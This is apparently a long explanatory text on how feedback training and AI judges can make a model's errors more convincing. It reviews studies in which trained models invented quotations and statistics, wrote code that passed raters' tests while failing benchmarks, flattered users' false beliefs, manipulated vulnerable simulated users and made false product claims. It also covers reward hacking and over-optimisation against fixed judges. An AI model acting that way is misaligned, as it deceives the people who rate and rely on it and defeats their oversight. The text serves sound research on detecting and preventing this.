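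Tests should also measure how often a critic leads the rater to reject correct answers. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, the rater approves an answer only if it is at least 75% likely to be correct, and the critic presents a plausible flaw in 90% of wrong answers and 30% of correct ones. The rater approves the answers in which the critic presents no flaw, 42 correct and 4 wrong. If the critic earns reward for every rejection, training may teach it to present a plausible flaw in 80% of correct answers. The rater then approves only 12 correct answers and the same 4 wrong ones. The rater approves 10% of wrong answers in both cases, so a developer who tracked only that rate would not notice that the rater now rejects 30 more correct answers.

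A full test needs four randomly assigned groups of raters, who see the answer alone, the answer with its justification, the answer with a critic's objections, or all three. All groups should have the same total time, so that the comparison includes the checking time raters lose by reading a second argument. Comparing the group that sees all three with the group that sees only the answer and justification shows what the objections add when raters already have the justification.

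## Testing whether feedback training makes wrong answers more convincing

To test whether feedback training made a model's justifications more misleading, a developer has to keep a copy of the model from before the training, have both versions answer the same questions, and give the answers to raters who don't know which version wrote them. The developer then compares the two versions on correctness, approval and wrong-approval rate. Comparing raters who see a justification with raters who don't can't replace this test, because it only shows how the justifications of one finished model affect people.

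All three figures are necessary. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 answers right before training and 70 after it, while the wrong-approval rate rises from 30% to 50%. Raters approve 15 wrong answers both times, so a count of wrong approvals shows no change even though the model has become more accurate and its errors more convincing.

The wrong-approval rate can also rise even when no error has become more convincing. Suppose raters approve 20% of a model's obvious errors and 60% of its subtle ones, and it makes 25 of each. The overall rate is 40%, but it rises to 60% if training removes only the obvious errors. To avoid this problem, the developer should compare the model before and after training on questions that both versions get wrong.

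### An experiment with 45 raters

Wen and colleagues made this comparison for questions about stories and for programs. They started with two small open models, Llama 2 7B for the stories and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for the programs, and first trained each to imitate good examples. These were the "before" versions. Reinforcement learning then produced three "after" versions, each with a different reward:

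- For one story model, the reward model predicted people's judgments of arguments from an earlier debate experiment.
- For the other story model, the reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models.
- For the program model, the reward depended on the two simplest tests. It correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the students' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

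The researchers hired 45 people to judge the story answers and kept 35 after a trial that screened out those who were inaccurate or agreed blindly with the model. To judge the programs, they hired 20 students and kept 10. These raters were probably harder to mislead than unscreened ones.

For each task, the sample had 250 questions. Both versions were right on about 100 of them, both were wrong on about 100, and only one was right on the other 50. The researchers reweighted the verdicts to match the models' natural mix of right and wrong answers. No rater saw the same question twice. Raters stated their confidence on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so "not sure" counted as a rejection.

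| | Stories, reward from judged arguments | Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong-approval rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the Chatbot Arena reward, it fell by 1.8 points.

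The table also makes it possible to work out where the extra approvals went. Every wrong verdict either approves a wrong answer or rejects a correct one. Measured as shares of all answers, this means that

change in wrong approvals = (change in approval + change in wrong verdicts − change in correctness) / 2

With the Chatbot Arena reward, the share of answers that were wrong but approved rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2, or 9.3 points, which accounts for almost all of the 9.4-point rise in approval. Wrong answers also account for almost all of the rise in approval for the programs, if the programs' correctness stayed constant. With the other story reward, raters approved about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and about 5 fewer correct ones.

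The wrong-approval rates come from the questions both versions got wrong, about 100 for each task. With one verdict per answer, the margin of error for a change is about 13 points, so chance is unlikely to explain rises of 18 to 24 points. The evidence on programs is weaker because only ten students judged them. Nine of the ten made more errors after the model was trained (p = 0.049). In the two story comparisons, 71% and 76% of raters made more errors (p = 0.003 for both).

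Carelessness doesn't explain the results either. Story raters used the full three minutes for both versions. Students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained a control version of each model with a reward for true correctness, and had people judge its answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and the wrong-approval rate rose much less than with the other rewards. The control's arguments about the stories were generally unconvincing, and raters often chose "not sure". These results suggest that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made errors more convincing.

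### What made the errors more convincing

Both versions of the story model invented evidence. The earlier version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained version made up quotations and statistics that fitted its answer. The earlier version also sometimes argued for one option and then switched to the other, while the trained version argued consistently for the option it picked. The trained version's faulty reasoning about causes was also harder to notice.

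Training made the programs' errors harder to catch with the students' usual checks. Wrong programs from the earlier version typically failed the first test a student wrote. Those from the trained version could pass all three to five of a student's tests, even though training had never used those tests. In one example, the trained version's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark tests. The earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark tests, but a student could easily find its error.

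The trained version's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that a reader can check separately) and more complicated logic. Students who couldn't follow a program relied on tests instead. They also used to look for lines that obviously fail on unusual inputs, but the trained version wrote fewer of these.

The researchers then tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity, but their method did little better than guessing. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger.

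### Faults in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code after noticing odd behaviour in their own copy of it. About 98% of a trained model's answers were the same letter, which was A in some runs and B in others. Even before reinforcement learning, the model answered B 88.5% of the time.

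Chandna and colleagues found two serious faults in the story task. The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so they couldn't check whether an answer or a quotation was right. The model in training did receive the story, but the code cut it to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The published description of the experiment mentions neither fault.

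The team that re-examined the experiment first reproduced the original pattern for the Chatbot Arena reward, in which the reward rose and correctness fell slightly. They then gave both models the full story, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, a model that could read longer texts. They also had it reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

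This is strong evidence that the original setup gave the model little chance to learn to answer correctly. The control slightly weakens that evidence, because training on true correctness did raise accuracy. If the control used the same shortened stories, the model could still learn something from them, perhaps from clues in the wording of the options.

Another run kept the new model and instructions but brought back both faults. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but the original pattern of accuracy falling while the reward rose did not return. Chandna and colleagues attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text, but this run doesn't support that, because the text was missing here too. The change of model or of instructions must have contributed, and Chandna and colleagues didn't test these separately.

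The re-examination's larger limits are that it repeated the training in only one of the three settings and had no human raters. It therefore shows that accuracy can rise when both models see the whole story, but not whether the remaining errors became more or less convincing. Suppose the wrong-approval rate had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2% while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Of every 100 answers, raters would have approved about 24 wrong ones before training and 20 after. Training would have been worthwhile overall, but the remaining errors would have been harder to catch.

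The program task had milder faults. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. The re-examiners did not expect these faults to explain most of the effect on programs, and did not retrain the program model. The program result is therefore less doubtful than the story results, although it comes from fewer raters.

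In their reply, the original researchers said they had made the reward models flawed on purpose, to imitate flawed human supervision. They had withheld the story because people with little time can't check a long text for every answer. They also said that shortened inputs are common in training software, especially at organisations with less computing power than the leading laboratories. They stood by their description of the effect as unintended because they had neither instructed the model to deceive nor explicitly rewarded it for deceiving, but they accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

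The reply is correct that nobody set out to reward deception, but it is less convincing as a defence of the experiment's realism. A rater with three minutes can search a story for a quotation, which is impossible for a reward model that doesn't have the story. The experiment shows what can happen when the reward comes from a judge much less informed than the raters. That is a narrower finding than the paper's claim about standard RLHF.

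### Why invented quotations earned a reward

Disclosure theory explains how the missing story could have produced these results. A reward model without the text can't check quotations, so every quotation is cheap talk. An invented quotation can receive as much reward as a real one, and the model in training can invent one for either option. That model usually hadn't seen the passage that would settle the question, so it could often support its answer only by inventing evidence.

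The reward model's weights stayed fixed during training, so it kept rewarding invented quotations that a rational receiver would eventually stop believing.

The human raters did have the story, but they still approved 65% to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers. One rater wrote that an invented quotation "directly states" the point in question.

This finding about people still holds after the re-examination. Under time pressure, some raters treat a quotation as if they had checked it, much as most people in the citation experiments did not open the sources.

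The theory may also explain why the original pattern disappeared in the run that brought back both faults. In their new instructions, Chandna and colleagues told the models that software would mark each quotation as genuine or unverified. If those marks remained in that run, quotations were still hard evidence, even though the reward model couldn't read the story. Nobody has tested this explanation. A developer could test it by training two models without giving the reward model the story, and marking the quotations for only one of them.

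### Comparing the program result with the rational limit

In their reconstruction of the program task, Chandna and colleagues measured an accuracy of 35% before reinforcement learning. Suppose a rational rater takes this as the prior, knows the reporting policy, and approves any program at least 50% likely to be correct. This rater would approve at most 54% (0.35/0.65) of wrong programs. The measured approval rate for wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, still below that limit.

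A threshold of one half fits the way Wen and colleagues paid the students. A verdict given with 100% confidence earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, one given with 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and "not sure" earned $2. A student who thinks a program has a 60% chance of being correct can therefore expect $5.80 from approving it with full confidence, $3.20 from approving it with 75% confidence, and $2 from "not sure". Full confidence in the likelier verdict always has the highest expected payment, so a student who cared only about money would approve any program they thought had more than a one-half chance of being correct, and would never express doubt.

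The comparison is only illustrative, because the students didn't know the model's accuracy or its policy. The researchers had balanced the sample so that about half the programs the students saw were correct. At a prior of one half, the limit is 100%, so a measured rate below it doesn't show that the students reasoned well.

Total errors are more informative. If 35% of programs are correct, rejecting every program gives a wrong verdict 35% of the time. The students' reweighted error rate was 31.3% before the model's training, slightly better than rejecting everything, and 45.7% after it, clearly worse. A rational rater who knew the model's accuracy and policy would do at least as well as one who rejected everything. After training, the students' beliefs or reasoning must therefore have been wrong, even though their wrong-approval rate was within the limit.

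### How training amplifies what the reward favours

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a habit more common. They studied sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β the strength of training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Let a be the share of answers that have the feature before training, and let M₁ and M₀ be the average multipliers for answers with and without it. The share after training is

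aM₁ / [aM₁ + (1 − a)M₀]

Suppose the model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time before training, and M₁ is twice M₀. After training, it agrees 0.4/1.2, or 33%, of the time. If all agreeing answers earn the same reward and all correcting answers earn the same lower reward, doubling β makes M₁ four times M₀, and the model agrees 50% of the time after training. Training can't amplify a feature that none of the model's answers had beforehand.

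The formula helps explain the dispute over the story task. A reward model that isn't given the story assigns similar multipliers to correct and wrong answers, so accuracy hardly changes, but it assigns larger multipliers to convincing arguments, which become more common. A reward model that is given the story also assigns larger multipliers to correct answers. But convincing wrong answers may still get larger multipliers than unconvincing ones, so accuracy can improve while errors become more persuasive.

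Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions.

They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made agreement more common on questions where the reward favoured it and rarer on the others. An average over all questions could therefore hide a problem in a large minority of them.

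Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents amplification, ln(M₁/M₀)/β, but didn't test it in training. Applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and training could exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Training on users' own ratings

Chatbot users often rate answers that flatter their own beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, because that person believes the mistake in the question and a separate rater may not.

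Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

This would barely change the average wrong-approval rate. If the rate rises from 20% to 90% for 2% of raters and stays the same for the others, the average rises by only 1.4 percentage points. In persuasion terms, the sender has learned a different reporting policy for each kind of receiver. A developer can look for this by comparing the model's answers to the same question from different users.

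Carroll, who does not dismiss the general risk, is also a co-author of the re-examination. Chandna and colleagues say that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, but they question how large the effect is when paid annotators provide the ratings.

### Ratings given after the consequences

Users might rate advice more accurately once they have seen how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot knew the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing gave the customer a utility of 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature gave −1. Buying a suitable product gave up to 1, with higher utility the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product.

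In simulations, training on ratings given immediately after the conversation raised satisfaction but pushed average utility below zero. The chatbot learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. In the alternative method, the simulated customer gave a rating after a language model had simulated the purchase and its outcome, and training on these ratings raised both satisfaction and utility.

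The researchers also recruited 200 people to use a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy a product, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
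| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two chatbots almost the same immediate ratings, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have missed the difference. With the first chatbot, people's satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

The method works because the outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product. Exaggeration can raise a customer's expectations, but it doesn't change which features the product has. Even an inaccurate simulation doesn't reward exaggeration, as long as the chatbot's claims don't affect the simulated outcome.

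The human results don't show how either trained chatbot compares with the model before training, because participants used only the two trained versions. Participants who didn't buy anything got no further information, so they couldn't use their second rating to penalise a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase. The method also works only when a later outcome reveals whether the chatbot's answer was true, as when someone buys a television. A wrong answer about history may have no visible consequence.

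*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80% after RLHF. In its shopping task, empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) also became more frequent. Checking each statement for accuracy wouldn't catch paltering.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on human raters with a current model. The closest recent studies use AI judges, so they can't show how people would respond, but they avoid some of the faults in the story task.

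In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73% and then fell, while the reward kept rising and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge saw the whole problem and the whole solution, so this failure can occur even when no text is missing. The timing of the test also matters, because a test at the peak would have shown only an improvement.

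*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026) shows why a control trained on correctness is useful. A model with 1.5 billion parameters didn't become measurably more accurate when an AI judge supplied the reward. Its accuracy rose by 5.4 points when it was rewarded for true correctness, so the lack of improvement was due to the judge's reward. A smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, made no clear progress with either reward, so its results can't show whether the judge's reward was the problem. The judge accepted one fluent answer that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

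One experiment suggests that telling raters to be harder to convince can backfire if they can't verify what they read. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models earned a reward for changing a simulated receiver's beliefs about historical court cases. With a stubborn receiver, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Training against a stubborn receiver also led to false information in a larger share of games than training against a neutral one. The reward was explicitly for persuasion, so this isn't evidence about ordinary feedback training.

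### A checklist for a sound study

1. Choose questions with answers that experts or computers can establish, and keep those answers out of the training reward.
2. Inspect the exact text that the trained model and the reward model receive. Give the same text to a strong model and see whether it can answer the questions. This check would have exposed the shortened stories before anyone hired a rater.
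3. Use a reward model that has the same evidence as the raters. If it has less, say so and treat the result as a test of that condition.
4. Save the model before training and at several points during it, since accuracy can rise before it falls.
5. Train a control on true correctness with the same inputs and number of steps. Repeat each training run, because chance differences can be large. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, two runs of the smaller control changed accuracy by −0.8 and +5.2 points.
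6. Assign answers to raters at random, hide which version wrote them, and don't show anyone the same question twice. Give every version the same time limit and record how much of it raters use.
7. Include some answers without their justifications, to see whether the justifications are what wins more approval for wrong answers.
8. Report correctness, approval of correct answers and approval of wrong ones separately. Give the wrong-approval rate both for all errors and for questions that every version got wrong.
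9. Collect enough errors and enough raters. With 400 shared errors instead of 100, the margin of error for a change in the wrong-approval rate falls from about 13 points to 7, but ten raters are still only ten people.
10. Look for groups of raters or kinds of question where the change is much larger than average.
11. Publish the code, the training inputs and the individual verdicts. Chandna and colleagues could find the faults in the story task only because the original code was public.

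## Using reward models and AI judges in place of people

During feedback training, most verdicts come from a reward model or an AI judge, and developers often leave its weights fixed for the whole run. A fixed judge applies the same standard however much the model it scores changes. In Bayesian persuasion, the receiver revises its trust when the sender's policy changes, which limits how often it wrongly approves. That limit no longer applies when the judge is fixed, because it can't make this revision.

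### Why averaging gives no protection

That limit exists because a rational rater's posteriors average to the prior, which a fixed judge's estimates don't have to do. In the earlier example, training made 95% of answers fluent, and a rater who didn't know about the change still gave fluent answers an 82% chance of being correct. A reward model trained on the older version's answers would also assign fluent answers an 82% chance, and it would assign the rest 11%. Its estimates would now average 78%, although only half the answers are correct.

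Unlike a human rater, the reward model can't become suspicious. Training can also query a fixed judge far more often than it could query a person and reinforce whatever scores well, so it can find weaknesses that nobody knew about.

### Sixteen justifications for one wrong answer

Suppose a judge approves a given wrong answer with probability 0.1 for each independently written justification. A system writes 16 justifications and submits the one that the judge scores highest. It fails only if the judge would have rejected all 16, so the chance of approval is

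1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 0.81

The judge's standard hasn't changed, and the average justification is no more convincing than before. The system has simply had more attempts.

To see what a better-informed judge would do, suppose that half of all answers are correct, a justification for a correct answer passes with probability 0.5, and the approval threshold is 75%.

| What the judge sees | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
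|---|---|---|
| One justification | 50% | 10% |
| The best of 16, which the judge takes for the only one | Over 99.9% | 81% |
| The best of 16, and the judge knows that 16 were written | 0% | 0% |
| All 16 | 96% | 1.7% |

In the third row, a passing justification implies only a 55% chance that the answer is correct, because the system can find one for nearly every answer. A judge that accounts for this approves nothing. In the last row, the judge approves an answer if at least 5 of its 16 justifications pass. The extra attempts now help the judge, because the system can't hide the failures.

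A judge that gives graded scores could instead raise its threshold for approval. To keep the wrong-approval rate at 10%, it would need a threshold that a single justification for a wrong answer meets only 0.66% of the time.

The 81% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. If the judge accepts every justification for 10% of wrong answers and none for the rest, writing 16 justifications works no better than writing one. Justifications from the same model will usually fall between these extremes. In reinforcement learning, the attempts are spread over the whole training run, so the judge can't correct for them by looking at drafts of the final answer.

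### How far optimisation can go

Researchers call the resulting failure over-optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which the score from a fixed reward model keeps rising while quality as people would judge it improves at first and then often declines.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2023 with a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. A smaller reward model learned from the gold model's choices, and the researchers then optimised a language model against the smaller one. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of K, a measure of how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point, and later fell. For choosing the best of N answers, the standard formula is

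K = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 1.8 for the best of 16 and 8.0 for the best of 8,192.

That work didn't establish how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the true gain:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit. More data raises it slowly. For large M, increasing the relevant comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the limit by only about 40%.

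Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters, which again replaced people. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new model. The highest true gain followed the predicted curve closely for reward models of three sizes, although for the smallest, the researchers couldn't distinguish this curve from growth proportional to ln M.

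Methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model, also deteriorate in a similar way, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable when the reward comes from a learned model. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model reduces this, but training may then need more steps.

Judges that reason before giving a score may stay more reliable as models train against them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), language models trained against small judges eventually earned near-maximum scores from them, whether or not the judges reasoned. A stronger judge that took no part in training gave low ratings to the models trained against non-reasoning judges, but its ratings of those trained against reasoning judges kept rising, especially after 700 to 1,000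 steps. The stronger judge was also a language model, so the late improvement could be real or could come from a strategy that works on both judges.

### What sways AI judges

A judge can approve a wrong answer because of the explanation given for it, even when the judge has everything it needs to check the answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 AI judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, keeping the answers the same while varying the explanations. There were 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones.

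| Average over 14 judges | No explanation | Plain explanation | Step-by-step reasoning | Deliberately persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved | 58% | 70% | 71% | 70% |
| Correct answers approved | 77% | 87% | 88% | 87% |

The judges became more willing to approve answers, with no clear change in their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed most of the effect. Empty text written in the style of an explanation slightly reduced approval, which suggests that support for the specific answer caused the increase. The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques but worked no better on average than plain explanations.

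The effect was largest among openly available models. Two of the six proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Even on a set of easy questions, where the judges answered 93% correctly themselves, persuasive explanations cut their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) compared judges that saw only the answer to a factual question with judges that also saw the reasoning behind it. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the answers, and 23% were correct. The rates below are calculated from the paper's published figures.

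| Judge | Wrong answers approved, without and with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50%, 86% | 16%, 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45%, 23% | 9%, 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29%, 8% | 9%, 44% |

The reasoning misled the weak judge but helped the stronger ones find errors. The stronger judges also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. But when the more capable DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, seeing the reasoning made every judge approve answers more often. The effect of seeing the reasoning therefore depends on how strong the judge is relative to the model it assesses, and a fixed judge can lose its advantage as that model improves.

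Newer AI judges respond differently to length and citations than older ones. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave judges from 2024 and 2026 the same pairs of answers, with the better answer already known, then changed how the better answer was presented and measured how much more or less often the judges chose it.

| Change to the better answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Median of five 2026 judges |
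|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | +9 points | −4 | −12 |
| Invented citation | +6 | −14 | −36 |
| Emotional tone | −16 | −61 | −68 |

Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's, beyond the changes that occurred when the researchers repeated the same prompt. For the 2026 judges, the figure was at most 6%. These judges show almost none of the best-known bias, position bias, but they now penalise padding and citations strongly enough to reject better answers. Some of the invented citations were implausible, so penalising them may have been reasonable. If the judges also penalise real citations, training on their verdicts could teach a model to leave out its sources.

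Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, found that citing invented sources can still mislead AI judges. They added made-up studies and institutions to false answers and left the correct answers plain. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 79% of the time, and Gemma 4 26B, a smaller open model, only 51%. A confident tone misled the judges less. When the false answers sounded confident and the correct ones hesitant, Claude was right 99% of the time and Gemma 93%.

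The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Yin and colleagues wrote the authority into answers to questions that often attract false beliefs, while Lukassen and colleagues added a citation to an otherwise unchanged answer. Yin and colleagues also didn't report accuracy on the same pairs without the added authority, so some of the errors may have had other causes. But warning the judges about false authority raised Claude's accuracy to 91% and Gemma's to 75%, which suggests that the authority caused many of the errors.

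A judge's written reasons are a poor way to detect such influences. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels attributing a text to a person or an AI shifted verdicts on creative writing by up to 22 points, and the judges never mentioned the labels in their explanations. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found similar results with more judges. To detect a bias, a developer has to change one feature at a time and compare the verdicts.

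### How AI judges compare with people

People and AI judges respond to explanations in similar ways. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the AI's explanations raised people's acceptance of wrong verdicts about as much as Cai and colleagues found among AI judges. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that people accepted more answers as correct after reading reasoning or explanations. When people saw the model's reasoning, 42% of the answers they approved were wrong. That share was lowest when they saw points for and against the answer.

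In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), AI judges agreed with human annotators overall about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. But individual judges rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers that annotators had simply marked as correct. A model trained against such a judge would learn to give the expected answer.

AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. The judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined cases where a fast model that outputs only verdicts had been confidently wrong. A panel of three stronger language models from different companies gave the same wrong verdict in 82 of 83 cases. Some of the human labels may have been mistaken, but the result is still a reason not to treat several AI judges as independent.

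If three independent judges each approve 20% of wrong answers, a majority approves about 10%. If they all make the same errors, the majority still approves 20%. Disagreement between judges is more useful for finding difficult cases. Human annotators in *CulturalRiddles* disagreed on 27% of the answers that divided the AI judges, more than eight times the rate for other answers. Sending those cases to people is sensible, but it won't catch errors that the judges share.

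An AI judge that matches human verdicts more closely isn't always better. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) points out that if people and AI judges both value some feature, removing the AI's preference for it can widen the gap between their verdicts. A developer should keep the preference if the goal is to predict human approval, but remove it if the goal is to identify correct answers and the feature has nothing to do with correctness.

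### What to give the judge

The judge needs at least the evidence that a careful rater would use. The reward models that never saw the text in the story task show what can happen when a judge lacks that evidence. When Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones, judges got worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation type. Access to logs and code similarly helped the AI auditor of research projects described earlier.

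Tools such as text search and automatic tests are most useful when they settle part of the question without relying on the judge's assessment, however persuasive the surrounding text is. As with human raters, the judge should receive the results directly, not through the model being judged.

A judge given a reference answer relies less on plausibility and its own knowledge, because it can compare the answer it is judging with a known one (*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, 2026). The reference should list any acceptable alternatives. It won't help with questions nobody has answered yet, and developers often need a judge most for those questions.

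Criteria help if they are specific. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), AI judges assessed explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they rated 84–89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely distinguished explanations whose advice would work from the rest, scoring 0.56 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

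The judges also had to say whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed. One judge scored 0.97 on this question, but it still took an exact computer check to find out which judges could answer it reliably. A developer should therefore test a list of criteria on cases with known answers before using it in training.

Instructions to be careful have less predictable effects. When Cai and colleagues told judges to decide conservatively, the rejection rate for wrong answers rose by 23 points for one model and fell by 1 point for another. Yin and colleagues also had judges criticise their own verdicts. Self-criticism helped in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias, but against false authority it corrected only 26% of Claude's errors, compared with 58% for a warning given beforehand.

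### Retraining the judge

A developer can update a judge's beliefs by having experts mark the current model's answers and training the judge on the results. In the fluent-answer example, the judge would then stop approving fluent answers.

This prevents the wrong approvals but doesn't help the judge recognise the correct answers. If fluency is as easy to produce for wrong answers as for correct ones, it no longer carries any information about which answers are correct, however often the developer retrains the judge. The judge then needs evidence that is hard to produce for wrong answers.

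The new labels also have to be better than ordinary ratings, or the judge will learn the raters' mistakes again. An expert who spends ten minutes on each answer needs about 167 hours to mark 1,000 of them, and the model keeps changing afterwards. The training data should also include answers from earlier rounds, as in the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, so that the judge doesn't forget older kinds of error.

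*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated retraining with a gold reward model as the source of labels. Over-optimisation decreased over successive rounds, but the improvement levelled off after about three, and some over-optimisation remained. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, whereas real raters make mistakes, so results with people could be worse.

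Between rounds, a developer can add penalties without retraining the judge. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a separate language model reads outputs during training, looks for suspicious patterns that the reward favours, and describes the behaviour to penalise. A judge then checks new outputs against the current list of descriptions. This method responds faster than expert labelling, but it can't penalise an error that the separate model also accepts as correct.

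### Auditing the judge during training

A developer can check whether training is exploiting the judge by keeping a hidden set of answers that experts have marked, say 200 wrong and 200 correct. The wrong answers should be plausible and come with strong justifications, because a judge that catches obvious errors may still miss these. Neither the judge nor the model in training should learn from this set.

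A fixed judge gives the same text the same score each time, apart from random variation, so the current model has to write new justifications for the hidden answers at each checkpoint. The original justifications are useful after the judge is retrained, because any change in their scores must come from the judge. Some models refuse to defend an answer they recognise as false, so the audit should also include a fresh sample of the model's own mistakes.

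Kenton and colleagues tracked their judge during training with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely verdicts match the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts carry no information. They defined reward hacking as a fall in this figure. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, of which the judge approves shares a and b,

MCC = (a − b) / √[(a + b)(2 − a − b)]

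An audit might produce these results:

| Training step | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 12% | 0.59 |
| 500 | 85% | 20% | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 45% | 0.48 |

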